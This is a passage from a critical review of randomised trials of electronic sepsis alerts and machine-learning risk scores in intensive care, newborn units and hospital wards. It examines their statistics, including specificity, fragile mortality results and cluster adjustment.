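Mortality was four percentage points higher with the alert. The rounded percentages and the p-value fit about 30 deaths with the alert and 23 without it, which would give a 95% confidence interval from roughly three percentage points lower to nine higher. Patients in the alert group began slightly sicker, with a median APACHE II score of 18 against 16, where higher scores mean more severe illness. That imbalance and chance are more likely explanations than harm from the alert, since it hardly changed any treatment that the researchers measured. But Hooper and colleagues went too far in describing the alert as safe, because a trial this size could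 easily miss an important increase in mortality.

### How well the rule identified sepsis

The study doctors' judgements of which patients were septic produce these counts:

| | Septic | Not septic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the rule | 180 | 262 | 442 |
| Did not meet the rule | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 182 | 320 | 502 |

The counts give a specificity of 18% (58 ÷ 320). The printed figure of 82% is the false-positive rate (262 ÷ 320). The negative predictive value, the share of patients below the threshold who did not have sepsis, is 97% (58 ÷ 60).

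The error matters because an alert with 99% sensitivity and 82% specificity would be very good. Among these 502 patients, it would give about 58 false alerts and be right about three times in four. The real alert gave 262 false alerts. Since 36% of the patients in the table were septic, a doctor who knew nothing else about a patient would have put the chance of sepsis at 36% before the alert and 41% after it. The absence of an alert was much more informative because it reduced the chance to 3%, but only 60 patients never met the rule, and the software had no message to tell doctors that a patient had not met it.

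Even these figures are approximate, because the table omits 58 of the 560 patients admitted to the unit during the trial. Some may have been excluded because they had already taken part during the same hospital stay or were under another team, but the paper does not account for them. The missing 58 must have met the rule, since only 60 of the 560 never did. Specificity would fall to 15% if none of the 58 was septic and stay at 18% if all of them were.

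The rows also differ in the period the study doctors assessed. For patients who met the rule, the doctors judged whether sepsis was present when the patient first met it. For the others, they considered the whole ICU stay. A patient who triggered an alert on Monday and became septic on Thursday therefore counts as a false alert. That is reasonable if the rule is meant to detect existing sepsis, but it may understate the value of a rule that also identifies patients who are about to develop it.

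Other ICUs have had far fewer alerts. Rauch, Fischer and colleagues (2013), in *Automated, electronic monitoring for early detection of sepsis*, followed 1,119 patients in a surgical ICU with software that used a modified SIRS rule. The doctors could not see the alerts. The software counted abnormal signs only if they persisted for an hour. Alerts fired for 149 patients (13%), compared with 88% in the Vanderbilt table. Half of the alerts (74) were for confirmed sepsis.

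Surgical patients differ from medical ones, and many are in intensive care only for a short period of observation, so the one-hour requirement can't explain all of the difference. The positive predictive value was only modestly better, at 50% against 41%, but doctors would have had many fewer messages to deal with. The Mayo Clinic's software produced only 69 alerts in three months in a 54-bed ICU, which suggests that the volume of alerts at Vanderbilt came from its rule and its patients, and that sepsis alerts in intensive care can be less frequent.

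### Why the Vanderbilt alert made no detectable difference

Hooper and colleagues thought that many patients were already receiving treatment when the alert went off, and their data support this. Half the alerts came within two hours of ICU admission, so many patients had probably met the rule before they arrived. Most had come from an emergency department, another hospital or another part of the same hospital, where doctors could already have started treatment. The 48% who were on antibiotics could benefit only if the alert led a doctor to change the drug.

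There is no sign that the alert helped patients who had not yet been treated, so earlier treatment does not seem to fully explain why it showed no benefit. Of the 231 patients not on antibiotics, 131 later received them, after a median of 5.2 hours with a visible alert and 5.1 hours with a silent one. In the most relevant group, the 61 patients who were septic and not on antibiotics, the medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours.

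This subgroup provides the best available evidence that the alert failed even where it had a chance to work, but that evidence is weak. Only 28 patients had a visible alert and 33 had a silent one. The lower quartile of the times was between one and two hours and the upper quartile was more than 12, so the comparison could easily have missed a gain of an hour or two. The result also doesn't show what went wrong. Doctors may already have suspected sepsis and been waiting for a test, or they may have read the alert and disagreed with it.

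Hooper and colleagues also cited the modest amount of fluid that patients received after the alert as evidence that treatment was already under way. But most patients may not have needed much fluid, since 59% of them were not septic.

Hooper and colleagues suggested a further explanation, that delays before nurses entered a temperature or a pulse in the record may have held back the alerts, particularly in sicker patients. This is plausible, but the trial has no data on it, since nobody knows when each patient's sepsis began. The software was too late for one patient assigned to the alert group, who died before the recorded data had triggered an alert.

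Software that reads bedside monitors directly would avoid the charting delay, and a Dutch trial set out to test such a system at almost the same time. The Netherlands Trial Register's *Early detection of sepsis* (2008) describes a randomised trial, in a surgical ICU, of Philips software that screened for SIRS and sepsis on the patient monitor itself. The trial covered patients admitted between January 2009 and March 2010. The researchers planned to compare how soon staff detected possible sepsis, first measured lactate and first completed the recommended early treatment. These are the right outcomes for settling the question, but the register entry contains no results.

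Hooper and colleagues considered whether the alert had no effect because their patients were not ill enough. The average APACHE II score was 17, lower than in many trials of sepsis treatment, and the trial included patients with sepsis but no organ failure. They noted that the alert still had no effect after adjusting for severity. However, this adjustment corrects for differences between the groups and doesn't show whether the alert works better in sicker patients, which would require comparing its effect in sicker and less sick patients. The paper's nearest analysis to this is of fluids given to patients with low blood pressure, who received 110 ml more with a visible alert, a difference that could well be due to chance.

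The last explanation was that the alert gave no advice, so it may have helped doctors to recognise sepsis without helping them to treat it. Hooper and colleagues therefore proposed pairing it with a system that suggested tests and treatment.

### Adding advice and an ordering tool

A second trial at the same hospital tested that idea. *An Electronic Tool for the Evaluation and Treatment of Sepsis* (2015) describes 407 patients in the medical and surgical ICUs over four months. Doctors had diagnosed all of them with sepsis, either on admission or in response to an electronic alert. The researchers randomised 218 to have the tool available and 189 to usual care, which included the alerts.

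The tool gathered sepsis-related data from the patient's record onto one display, applied logic rules to assess how severe the sepsis was and how the patient was responding, informed doctors about the treatment guidelines, and let them enter orders quickly.

The primary outcome was the time to complete every element the patient needed from the six-hour "resuscitation bundle". The bundle, a set of treatments and tests that guidelines recommend giving together, came from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort to standardise sepsis care.

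The hazard ratio was 1.98 in favour of the tool (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 5.20, p = 0.159). The tool also had no significant effect on the time to any single element of the bundle. ICU mortality, days alive outside the ICU and days alive off the ventilator did not differ between groups.

Patients with the tool completed the bundle at an estimated twice the rate of patients without it, but the interval runs from a rate 25% lower to one five times as high. This primary result is too imprecise to show that the tool had no effect. In a simple model with two groups of about this size, an interval that wide would result from only around 17 completed bundles. Very few patients seem to have received every element they needed, so the trial provided little information about its primary outcome. A drawback of an all-or-nothing measure is that a patient who gets four elements out of five counts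 the same as one who gets none.

Doctors used the tool to enter orders in only 28% of the cases where they could have done so. This low use is the paper's suggested explanation for the lack of effect, and is probably part of it. If the tool doubled the rate of bundle completion in those 28% of cases and made no difference in the rest, the overall hazard ratio would be about 1.28, and a trial would need roughly 500 completed bundles for an 80% chance of detecting it. If this is roughly how the tool works, the trial had almost no chance of detecting the effect, and the observed ratio of 1.98 was as high as it was largely because of luck.

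The 28% may understate how many doctors used the tool, because a doctor could read its assessment and then place the orders through the usual screen. Other doctors may have had no reason to open the tool because they had already ordered everything. Low use could therefore mean that the tool was awkward, that doctors did not trust it, or that they did not need it, and a hospital would respond differently to each of these.

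The two Vanderbilt trials tested different steps between warning and outcome. In the first, the groups differed only in whether doctors saw the alert, so the trial isolated the alert's effect. In the second, both groups had alerts and a diagnosis, so the trial isolated the effect of a tool that gave advice and made ordering easier once doctors had recognised sepsis. No result from the second trial, including the null result it found, could have shown whether alerts work.

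Neither trial compared using both the alert and the tool with using neither, which is the choice facing a hospital with no system. Together, the two results are only weak evidence that using both doesn't work, because each result is compatible with a useful benefit and because the alert could make the tool more effective by prompting doctors to open it.

### Other randomised evidence

For the 2018 Cochrane review *Automated monitoring for the early detection of sepsis in patients receiving care*, reviewers looked for randomised trials that compared automated sepsis monitoring with standard care in ICUs. They excluded trials of patients already diagnosed with sepsis, which rules out the second Vanderbilt trial. They found only three reports, with 442, 680 and 77 patients. The first is the trial by Hooper and colleagues. The reviewers could not establish whether the three reports described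 separate trials or the same one, and could not reach the investigators to ask.

The largest report is the most favourable to alerts, with a median time to antibiotics of 5.6 hours with the alert and 7.8 hours without it. This reduction of 2.2 hours is consistent with the trial of 442 patients, whose confidence interval extends to a reduction of 3.8 hours. But the report did not state how many patients these medians came from, so nobody can calculate how precise the difference is. If its 680 patients include those 442, it also isn't independent evidence. In the smallest report, mortality at 14 days was 20% with the alert and 21% without it. Cochrane rated all of this evidence very low quality and drew no conclusion about whether the alerts help, which seems right.

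Few trials have followed. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, which searched the literature up to December 2021, found six randomised trials of sepsis alerts across all hospital settings. One randomised trial in intensive care reported fewer deaths, but its alerts came from a machine-learning model.

The Mayo Clinic's trial in late 2015 compared only ways of delivering alerts. Every alert was visible, and the software randomly assigned each one to the doctor's pager, the screen of the electronic record, or a personal phone or tablet. The researchers planned for 240 alerts but stopped after 48 because the phone system never worked. The software assigned 22 alerts to phones, but each time it failed to detect the necessary app and sent the alert to a pager instead. Doctors acknowledged alerts after a median of 102 minutes by pager and 169 minutes on the record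 screen, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.15). Among patients who completed the treatment bundle, the median time from alert to completion was almost the same, at 164 and 159 minutes. With so few alerts, the trial provides little evidence about which method is best. Its more useful finding is that the phone alerts, which had worked in a pilot, depended on busy doctors keeping an app open throughout a shift.

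A larger trial suggests that a message can change treatment when it is about a specific step staff have not yet taken. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2023) covered emergency patients and inpatients at one hospital from December 2020 to November 2021, so its results aren't specific to intensive care. An ordinary alert first prompted the clinician to say whether sepsis was likely. If the clinician said it was, the software tracked the three-hour treatment bundle and generated a reminder page when a deadline was less than an hour away and part of the bundle was still missing. Clinicians received these pages in alternate weeks.

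Of 3,269 enrolled patients, 1,377 reached the point where the software generated a reminder. Clinicians ordered the whole bundle on time for 29.6% of these patients in the reminder weeks and 21.1% in the other weeks, a difference of 8.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 13.1). Staff delivered it on time for 22.7% and 17.1%, respectively, so about one additional patient received complete care for every 18 with reminders.

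Mortality was 8.4% with reminders and 8.3% without. According to the paper, the trial was too small to test whether better adherence saves lives, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about three percentage points in either direction. Many of these patients may not have had sepsis, and so may not have needed the bundle, even though a clinician had thought sepsis likely. Doctors stopped antibiotics within 48 hours in about a third of each group, and more than two thirds of patients had no pathogen in any culture, although a negative culture does not exclude infection.

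The alternating weeks are a weakness because patients entered the trial only when a clinician agreed that sepsis was likely. Clinicians who knew it was a reminder week might have been more reluctant to agree, because agreeing could bring more pages. The similar group sizes (670 and 707) are mildly reassuring, and such a bias would have to be fairly strong to explain the whole difference in orders. The result is reasonable evidence that reminders improve adherence, but not that the initial sepsis alert does, because clinicians in both groups received that alert.

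The trial best able to give a more precise answer on SIRS alerts enrolled 12,284 inpatients at NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients (SEPTIC-IP)* describes four groups: no visible alert, a pop-up for nurses, a pop-up for prescribers, or both. This "factorial" design lets researchers use every patient to test both pop-ups. If the groups are equal in size, researchers can compare about 6,100 patients with a nurse alert to about 6,100 without one, and do the same for the prescriber alert.

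Its eligibility rules also address the main problem at Vanderbilt. The prescriber alert excludes patients who already have orders for sepsis treatment, and the nurse alert excludes those who have already received it. According to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2023), the primary outcome is whether staff measure lactate, take two blood cultures and give a new intravenous antimicrobial within three hours of the first alert. Enrolment began in November 2023 and follow-up ended in July 2024, but the record, last updated in September 2024, contains no results.

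Even a clear result from this trial might not show whether the alerts help patients in intensive care. Patients from any inpatient area except maternity units are eligible, including those in ICUs, but most hospital beds are on wards. The effect in ICUs, where nurses already watch patients closely, could be smaller than the average across the hospital. The investigators could report results for ICU patients separately, although the smaller number of patients would make that estimate less precise.

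## Machine-learning and statistical warnings in intensive care

Three randomised trials of warnings based on statistical models have reported fewer deaths, whereas none of the SIRS alert trials in intensive care has. One enrolled 142 adults in San Francisco, one about 3,000 very small newborns, and one about 60,000 patients on a mixture of wards and ICUs. The San Francisco trial reported the largest effect but is the least reliable. The newborn trial is the best evidence that such a warning can save lives in intensive care, although its mortality result only just reached statistical significance.

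### A sepsis prediction algorithm in San Francisco

Between December 2016 and February 2017, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco tested software from Dascena in two adult ICUs with a total of 32 beds. Every hour, the algorithm used each patient's age, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature, breathing rate, blood oxygen and any available laboratory results to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 for severe sepsis, the older term for sepsis with organ dysfunction. If the score went above 80, the charge nurse, who runs the shift, received a phone call that contained no treatment advice. A nurse then examined the patient and, if infection seemed likely, a doctor assessed the patient and ordered the hospital's standard sepsis treatment.

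The hospital's existing detector, which applied fixed thresholds for SIRS and organ dysfunction, also monitored patients in both groups. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding predictions to a rule-based alert. The researchers randomised every adult admitted to the two units, with or without sepsis.

| Outcome | Existing detector only (75 patients) | Detector and algorithm (67 patients) | Published one-sided p | Two-sided p |
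|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hospital stay (primary outcome) | 13.0 days | 10.3 days | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| Mean ICU stay | 8.4 days | 6.3 days | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Died in hospital | 16 (21.3%) | 6 (9.0%) | 0.018 | 0.035 |

The researchers used one-sided tests throughout. With two-sided tests, the difference in the primary outcome is no longer significant, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a stay 5.7 days shorter with the algorithm to one 0.3 days longer.

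The trial was also much too small. The researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-day reduction in hospital stay and expected to enrol about 150 patients, but stays varied so much that they would have needed about 460 in each group, even with a one-sided test.

### How fragile the mortality result is

The difference in deaths looks more convincing than the difference in stay, but it depends on one or two patients. The table below shows how the two-sided p-value would change if one more patient had died in either group. It gives p-values from the researchers' own test, which relies on an approximation that works best with large numbers, and from Fisher's exact test, which does not need the approximation and is often used when there are few deaths.

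| Deaths without and with the algorithm | Researchers' test, two-sided | Fisher's exact test, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 6 (as published) | 0.035 | 0.062 |
| 16 and 7 | 0.071 | 0.11 |
| 17 and 6 | 0.021 | 0.039 |

One more death in the algorithm group would make the mortality result non-significant on the researchers' test, and the published result is already non-significant on Fisher's test. Two more deaths would make it non-significant even on the original one-sided test. The scenario in the last row could plausibly apply because one control patient left for hospice care and the researchers counted that patient as alive, so classifying a single patient differently can change whether the mortality result is significant.

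The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. With so few patients, a difference in mortality had to be at least about 11.5 percentage points to reach two-sided significance, so any significant result from this trial was bound to show a very large effect. If the control group's death rate had applied to the algorithm group, about 14 of its patients would have died instead of six.

The algorithm seems unlikely to have prevented eight deaths. The researchers cite a 2006 study by Kumar and colleagues, in which survival from septic shock fell by 7.6% for each hour's delay in treatment, and they acknowledge that this estimate is disputed. In the algorithm group, 31 patients received antibiotics, on average 2.76 hours earlier than control patients. Even if all 31 had been in septic shock and each hour gained had raised survival by 7.6 percentage points, the earlier treatment would have saved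 six or seven of them. Diagnosis codes recorded septic shock in only one patient in the algorithm group.

The published percentages also imply that half of the deaths were among patients without a sepsis-related code. Among patients with such a code, 8 of 20 died in the control group and 3 of 22 in the algorithm group. Among the other patients, 8 of 55 died in the control group and 3 of 45 in the algorithm group. Mortality was therefore about half as high with the algorithm even among patients with no recorded sepsis, whom a sepsis warning should hardly affect. Early treatment could have prevented some patients from getting a sepsis code, but there is no sign that this happened often, because the codes were slightly more common in the algorithm group (33% against 27%). A simpler explanation is that the control patients were sicker or that more of them died by chance.

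The table of patient characteristics has no severity score, so it doesn't show whether one group was sicker than the other. In the algorithm group, 24% of patients were coded as having sepsis but not its more severe forms, against 12% of the control group. Severe sepsis and septic shock were more common among control patients (11 cases against 6). The researchers suggest that earlier treatment stopped sepsis from progressing, but it is equally possible that the control group had worse cases from the start by chance. The algorithm group, however, had more patients with cancer (48% against 35%).

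All five authors had financial ties to Dascena. Two were employees, who did the statistical analysis and helped draft the paper. The other three had research grants from the company. Public grants paid for the work.

### The case for the San Francisco result

The researchers base their case mainly on the agreement between several findings. Patients in the algorithm group received antibiotics earlier, had blood cultures 2.79 hours earlier, had shorter hospital stays and died less often. Earlier work had suggested that the algorithm could predict severe sepsis up to four hours ahead, which is consistent with treatment starting nearly three hours sooner. They also point out that deaths shorten hospital stays, so the higher mortality in the control group may have hidden part of the reduction in stay.

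The treatment times are the most interesting part of this argument because the Vanderbilt alert produced no such gain. But the paper gives no confidence interval for them and does not state the point from which they were measured. The comparison also covers only patients who received antibiotics (39 in the control group and 31 with the algorithm) or had blood cultures taken (30 and 22). Without the number of phone calls, readers cannot tell how many of these patients the algorithm could have affected.

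The researchers also credit the algorithm's accuracy. On the trial's data, its sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, and its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.68 for SIRS. However, for this assessment they defined severe sepsis as two SIRS signs and two signs of organ dysfunction within the same hour, without requiring an infection, so a patient bleeding after an operation could meet the definition. The algorithm also used some of the same measurements as the definition, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve.

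They acknowledge that the calls may also have helped by drawing attention to high-risk patients in general. This would still be a benefit of the software, and could even explain fewer deaths among patients without sepsis, but a hospital might then get the same benefit from a simpler score. The results justify a larger trial, but they are a poor basis for expecting mortality to fall by half.

### Later trials of sepsis prediction in adults

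No larger trial has confirmed the result. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026), which covers a search up to November 2025, lists only one sepsis prediction trial with lower mortality, and it is almost certainly this one. The better-known evidence for the Johns Hopkins system TREWS, which Scientific American describes, comes from a study that did not randomise patients.

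The closest successor is a Swedish trial of NAVOY Sepsis, an algorithm that predicts the onset of sepsis from four hours of vital signs, blood gases and laboratory results. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (2024) describes the trial, which ran in the ICU at Skåne University Hospital in Malmö between December 2020 and September 2021. The researchers randomised 304 adults to active alerts or to standard care with silent predictions.

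Although it was randomised, this trial mainly tested accuracy. The registry entry, *Early Prediction of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients Using a Machine Learning Algorithm*, lists accuracy as the primary endpoint and AlgoDx, the algorithm's maker, as the sponsor. The silent group was useful for measuring accuracy because a correct warning can look false if staff treat the patient and sepsis never develops. The San Francisco researchers gave the same reason for not tracking their algorithm's accuracy during their trial.

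NAVOY predicted sepsis three hours before onset with 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity. If one patient in five developed sepsis, slightly under half of its alerts would be correct, similar to the 41% for the Vanderbilt rule. But a correct NAVOY alert comes before the patient meets the definition of sepsis, so it is more likely to give staff new information. The paper's abstract gives no comparison of treatment times or deaths between the two groups, and a trial of 304 patients would have had little chance of detecting a difference in deaths.

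### Heart-rate monitoring in newborns

Sepsis is one of the main dangers for infants who weigh less than 1,500 grams at birth, who often spend two months in intensive care. Its early signs are subtle, and it may already be severe by the time it is obvious. Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011), in *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring*, tested a score that detects changes in the heartbeat hours or days before doctors would diagnose sepsis.

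A healthy infant's heart rate varies constantly. Early in sepsis it often becomes unusually steady, with occasional brief slowdowns. The score, called HeRO, combines three measures:

- how much the intervals between heartbeats vary (their standard deviation)
- *sample asymmetry*, which picks up the slowdowns
- *sample entropy*, which reflects how irregular the heart rate is

The first measure isn't enough by itself because each slowdown adds variation, so an infant with a dangerously steady heart rate and a few slowdowns could look normal. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for estimating probabilities, combines the measures into a score, which is the infant's risk of sepsis over the next 24 hours relative to the average. The average risk in the trial was 0.62%, so a score of 4 means a risk of about 2.5%, and about 39 in 40 infants with that score will not develop sepsis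 within a day.

Staff would find it very hard to see this pattern themselves. According to *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*, the average heart rate in the trial rose only from 159 to 160 beats a minute around the time of diagnosis, while the average score rose visibly. The Vanderbilt alert was very different because it relied on numbers that nurses had typed in.

From 2004 to 2010, the researchers randomised 3,003 infants in nine newborn ICUs and analysed 2,989. Every infant had the monitor, but staff could see the score for only half of them. The display showed the current score, updated hourly, and a graph of the past five days. It had no alarm or threshold, so it was not an alert in the strict sense. The researchers told staff that a rising score should prompt them to examine the infant and consider blood tests, but did not require any action.

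The primary outcome was the number of days alive and off a ventilator in the 120 days after randomisation. Infants with a visible score had 95.9 such days and those with a hidden score had 93.6, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.08). Time on the ventilator was almost identical in the two groups, so the difference came from survival. The researchers designed the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of two days, but outcomes varied so widely that the real chance was about one in three.

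Deaths were a secondary outcome. Among infants whose score was visible, 122 of 1,500 died (8.1%), compared with 152 of 1,489 in the control group (10.2%). This is about one fewer death for every 48 infants with a visible score. The hazard ratio was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.99, p = 0.04).

This result is also statistically fragile. In a simple comparison of the two death rates, one more death in the display group would raise the two-sided p-value from 0.049 to 0.058. Mortality was one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for multiple testing. But this result is much more credible than the San Francisco one because it rests on 274 deaths instead of 22, a reduction of about a fifth is more plausible than one of more than half, and no hospital had higher mortality with the display.

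The display group had 30 fewer deaths than the control group, and deaths after proven sepsis, which a sepsis warning should reduce, accounted for 25 of that difference. Proven sepsis was about equally common in both groups, but 36 of the 358 infants with sepsis whose score was visible died within 30 days of their first episode (10.0%), compared with 61 of 379 in the control group (16.1%). Staff took about 10% more blood cultures in the display group, which could have made its infections look milder by detecting more mild cases. If that had happened often, though, the display group should have had more proven sepsis, and it had slightly less.

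Most of the benefit seemed to be in infants below 1,000 grams, whose mortality was 13.2% with the display and 17.6% without. Heavier infants rarely died, so the trial provides little evidence about them, and the difference in effect between the two weight groups was not significant (p = 0.22). The clearest drawback was the extra blood cultures. Infants with a visible score also spent 15.7 days on antibiotics, compared with 15.0 for those without, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

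Moorman and colleagues did not study how the display saved lives, but *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, a later account by the trial's investigators, states that the mechanism was as intended and that infants with sepsis were saved. The figures on deaths after sepsis support this, but nobody has shown that staff treated infants sooner when the score was visible. This is hard to measure because researchers can't know when an infant's sepsis began.

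Two investigators owned shares in the company that makes the monitor. The company supplied the equipment and software, and corrected some database entries when study staff asked it to. An independent statistician analysed the data.

Later analyses of the same infants also favour the display. Fairchild, Schelonka and colleagues examined bloodstream infections in *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial*. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* reports mortality after infection of 11.8% with the display and 19.6% without. It also cites a follow-up in which more of the infants with a bacterial infection survived without neurodevelopmental impairment if they had been in the display group. More infants in the display group went home alive before day 120 (83.6% against 80.1%). These findings make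 the original result more coherent, but they are not independent of it, because a chance difference in deaths would appear in all of them.

There has been no second trial. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring*, a 2025 review, still relies on this one for the claim that such monitoring reduces deaths from sepsis. The last infant joined the trial in 2010, and a display might save fewer lives now if newborn units have become better at preventing or recognising infection.

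### Risk displays for older patients

Some of the same researchers later tried a similar approach with adults. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a display of patients' changing risk on an 85-bed heart ward, outside intensive care. The researchers randomised groups of beds, covering 10,422 hospital visits. As in the newborn trial, staff received training but did not have to respond in any particular way.

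The display did not increase the number of hours patients spent free of a serious event, such as death, cardiac arrest or an emergency transfer to intensive care. The score did contain useful information, since patients with a large spike stayed in hospital twice as long on average as the others (6.8 days against 3.4). Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with a display. Keim-Malpass and colleagues removed these patients from the analysis when they moved, and report that sicker patients tended to move to beds with one. These moves weaken the comparison and could have hidden a benefit. They also suggest that clinicians valued the display.

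*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a hospital-wide trial of a more active warning, which had a better result. An algorithm read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and sent physicians a warning about patients at high risk of death. The trial included 39 physicians and 15,965 patients and met its primary outcome. Like HeRO, the algorithm looked for patterns that a clinician might not see. But the trials differ in too many ways to show whether sending a message works better than displaying a score.

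The evidence is weaker in children's intensive care. In *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, Spaeder, Lee and colleagues compared one unit before and after it installed a risk display, without randomisation. Cardiac arrests became less frequent, but the change was not statistically significant.

### Warnings based on nurses' records

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change, and they respond by checking the patient more often. CONCERN, an early warning system developed by a team under Sarah Rossetti at Columbia University, looks for that response in the patient's record. The protocol, which Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) published as *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists signals such as how often nurses record vital signs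 and add comments to them, what they write in their notes, and whether they give as-needed drugs or withhold scheduled ones.

A logistic regression combines these signals from the past 12 hours into a colour beside the patient's name. Green means low risk, yellow means increased risk, and red means the patient is already showing signs of deterioration. The developers set the thresholds so that 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow. On a 30-bed ward, that is six to eight yellow patients at a time and usually one red patient or none. Clinicians can click on the colour to see the reasons for it, but no message interrupts them.

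The researchers randomised whole units in two American health systems and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. NEJM Journal Watch reports that, across the 74 units, 0.55% of patients died in the intervention group and 0.95% in the usual-care group, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Liu's *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation* reports that the trial covered 60,893 hospital encounters and gives an adjusted hazard ratio for death of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Hospital stays were about 9% shorter, judging by the published ratio of 0.91. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* puts the reduction at more than half a day.

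Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter (hazard ratio 1.25, 1.09 to 1.43), although the protocol had listed them among the bad outcomes that the system was supposed to reduce. Staff may have recognised deterioration earlier and moved patients in time. This explanation came after the result, but it is plausible because mortality fell. Liu points out that a hospital that adopts the system may need more ICU beds.

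The mortality result is far stronger than the one from San Francisco, with roughly 450 deaths if the groups were about equal in size. The main statistical question is how similar patients in the same unit were. The confidence interval is about as narrow as it would be if the researchers had randomised patients individually. Either the risk of death differed little between units after adjustment, or the analysis didn't allow enough for similarity within units. The average unit had more than 800 encounters, so even an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.002 would multiply the variance by about 2.6 (the design effect). If the published interval made no allowance for this, the corrected one would run from about 0.47 to 0.88, still a clear benefit. The result would lose statistical significance only at an ICC above about 0.005.

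The score also depends on how nurses keep records. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher who discussed the trial in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, notes that charting habits differ between hospitals, units and nurses on the same unit. A hospital with different habits might need to recalibrate the score. On a busy shift, nurses may take vital signs on time but enter them later, which might weaken the signal.

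It is unclear whether CONCERN helps patients already in intensive care. The protocol covered acute wards and ICUs and specified an analysis that allowed for their different death rates, but neither the university's statement nor the summaries by Liu and NEJM Journal Watch give a separate result for ICUs. The low mortality suggests that most patients in the trial were on wards. If about 10% of ICU patients died, as in the Australian and New Zealand units that Hughes-Gooding and colleagues studied, ICU patients made up at most about a tenth of the usual-care group, even if all the deaths were among them.

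The effect would probably also be smaller in an ICU. Frequent checks are routine there, so they stand out less than on a ward. ICU nurses can also more easily tell a doctor directly about a concern. If CONCERN saves lives mainly by getting patients into intensive care sooner, it can't do that for patients who are already there.

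## Sepsis alerts on wards and in emergency departments

Staff watch patients less closely on a general ward than in an ICU, and in an emergency department they may have only just met the patient and not yet started treatment. An alert is therefore more likely to give staff new information in these settings than in the Vanderbilt ICU, where Hooper and colleagues found no detectable benefit.

The largest of these trials, SCREEN, tested an alert on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia and was published online in *JAMA* in December 2024. Its main analysis showed 15% fewer deaths in hospital with the alert, but only after a statistical correction for changes that included the Covid-19 pandemic. The smaller trials mostly measured treatment, and their results were mixed.

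### What SCREEN tested

The alert used qSOFA, a quick check of breathing, blood pressure and mental state. Arabi and colleagues explain that the software sent an alert when a patient had two of the three signs within 12 hours, even if they did not occur together. Low blood pressure at 08:00 and fast breathing at 18:00 would be enough. Nurses recorded vital signs every four hours and consciousness every 12, so an alert could come hours after the patient's condition changed.

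On wards with visible alerts, a pop-up prompted the bedside nurse to notify the medical team and record that they had done so. The charge nurse's handheld device also sounded. When a doctor opened the patient's file, another pop-up prompted them to assess the patient and decide whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. Answering "yes" silenced the alert for 24 hours, and "no" silenced it for 12. If the doctor chose "remind me later", the message returned the next time a doctor opened the file.

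Managers also pressed staff to respond, using a dashboard that showed how many alerts staff on each ward had acknowledged and how quickly. The targets were 15 minutes for nurses and 30 for doctors. Staff had training before their ward switched over and feedback every two weeks afterwards. Doctors chose the treatment themselves, and nobody monitored whether they followed the sepsis guidelines. SCREEN therefore tested an alert combined with training and performance feedback, and a hospital that installed only the software might not get the same result.

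The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises new trials, the researchers analysed 60,055 patients on 43 wards, after excluding two of the original 45. They left out patients who already had a do-not-resuscitate order on reaching the ward. They counted each patient under the first ward that admitted them, even if the patient later moved to a ward in the other group.

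### Fewer deaths, but only after adjustment

Before adjustment, 937 of 29,442 patients with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days (3.18%), compared with 961 of 30,613 patients with silent alerts (3.14%). After adjustment, the relative risk was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), or about one death prevented for every 206 patients admitted.

The physician Adam Cifu argued in Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* that the benefit was minuscule. He took the raw difference to be one fewer death per 1,000 patients, but raw mortality was slightly higher with the alert. Readers correctly replied that the raw difference is the wrong number to use, because the two groups were in hospital at different times. Most of the silent-alert patients came in 2019 and early 2020, and most of the visible-alert patients came later. Covid-19 was present on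 admission in 11.8% of patients with visible alerts and 5.2% of those with silent ones.

Given these figures, a benefit could reasonably appear only after adjustment. If the relative risk of 0.85 is correct, 3.74% of the patients with visible alerts would have died without the alerts, 0.6 percentage points more than in the silent group. The additional Covid patients could explain the whole gap if their mortality was about nine percentage points higher than other patients', which is quite plausible for 2020 and 2021.

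It is harder to tell whether the researchers adjusted enough, because their planned model might not fully remove a trend that all the wards shared. If doctors became better at treating Covid during the trial, later patients would have survived more often than earlier ones on similar wards, and the analysis could wrongly credit the alert. The bias could also run the other way, because later patients may have been sicker in ways the model left out. For example, 22.7% of patients with visible alerts had weakened immune systems, compared with 15.8% of those with silent ones.

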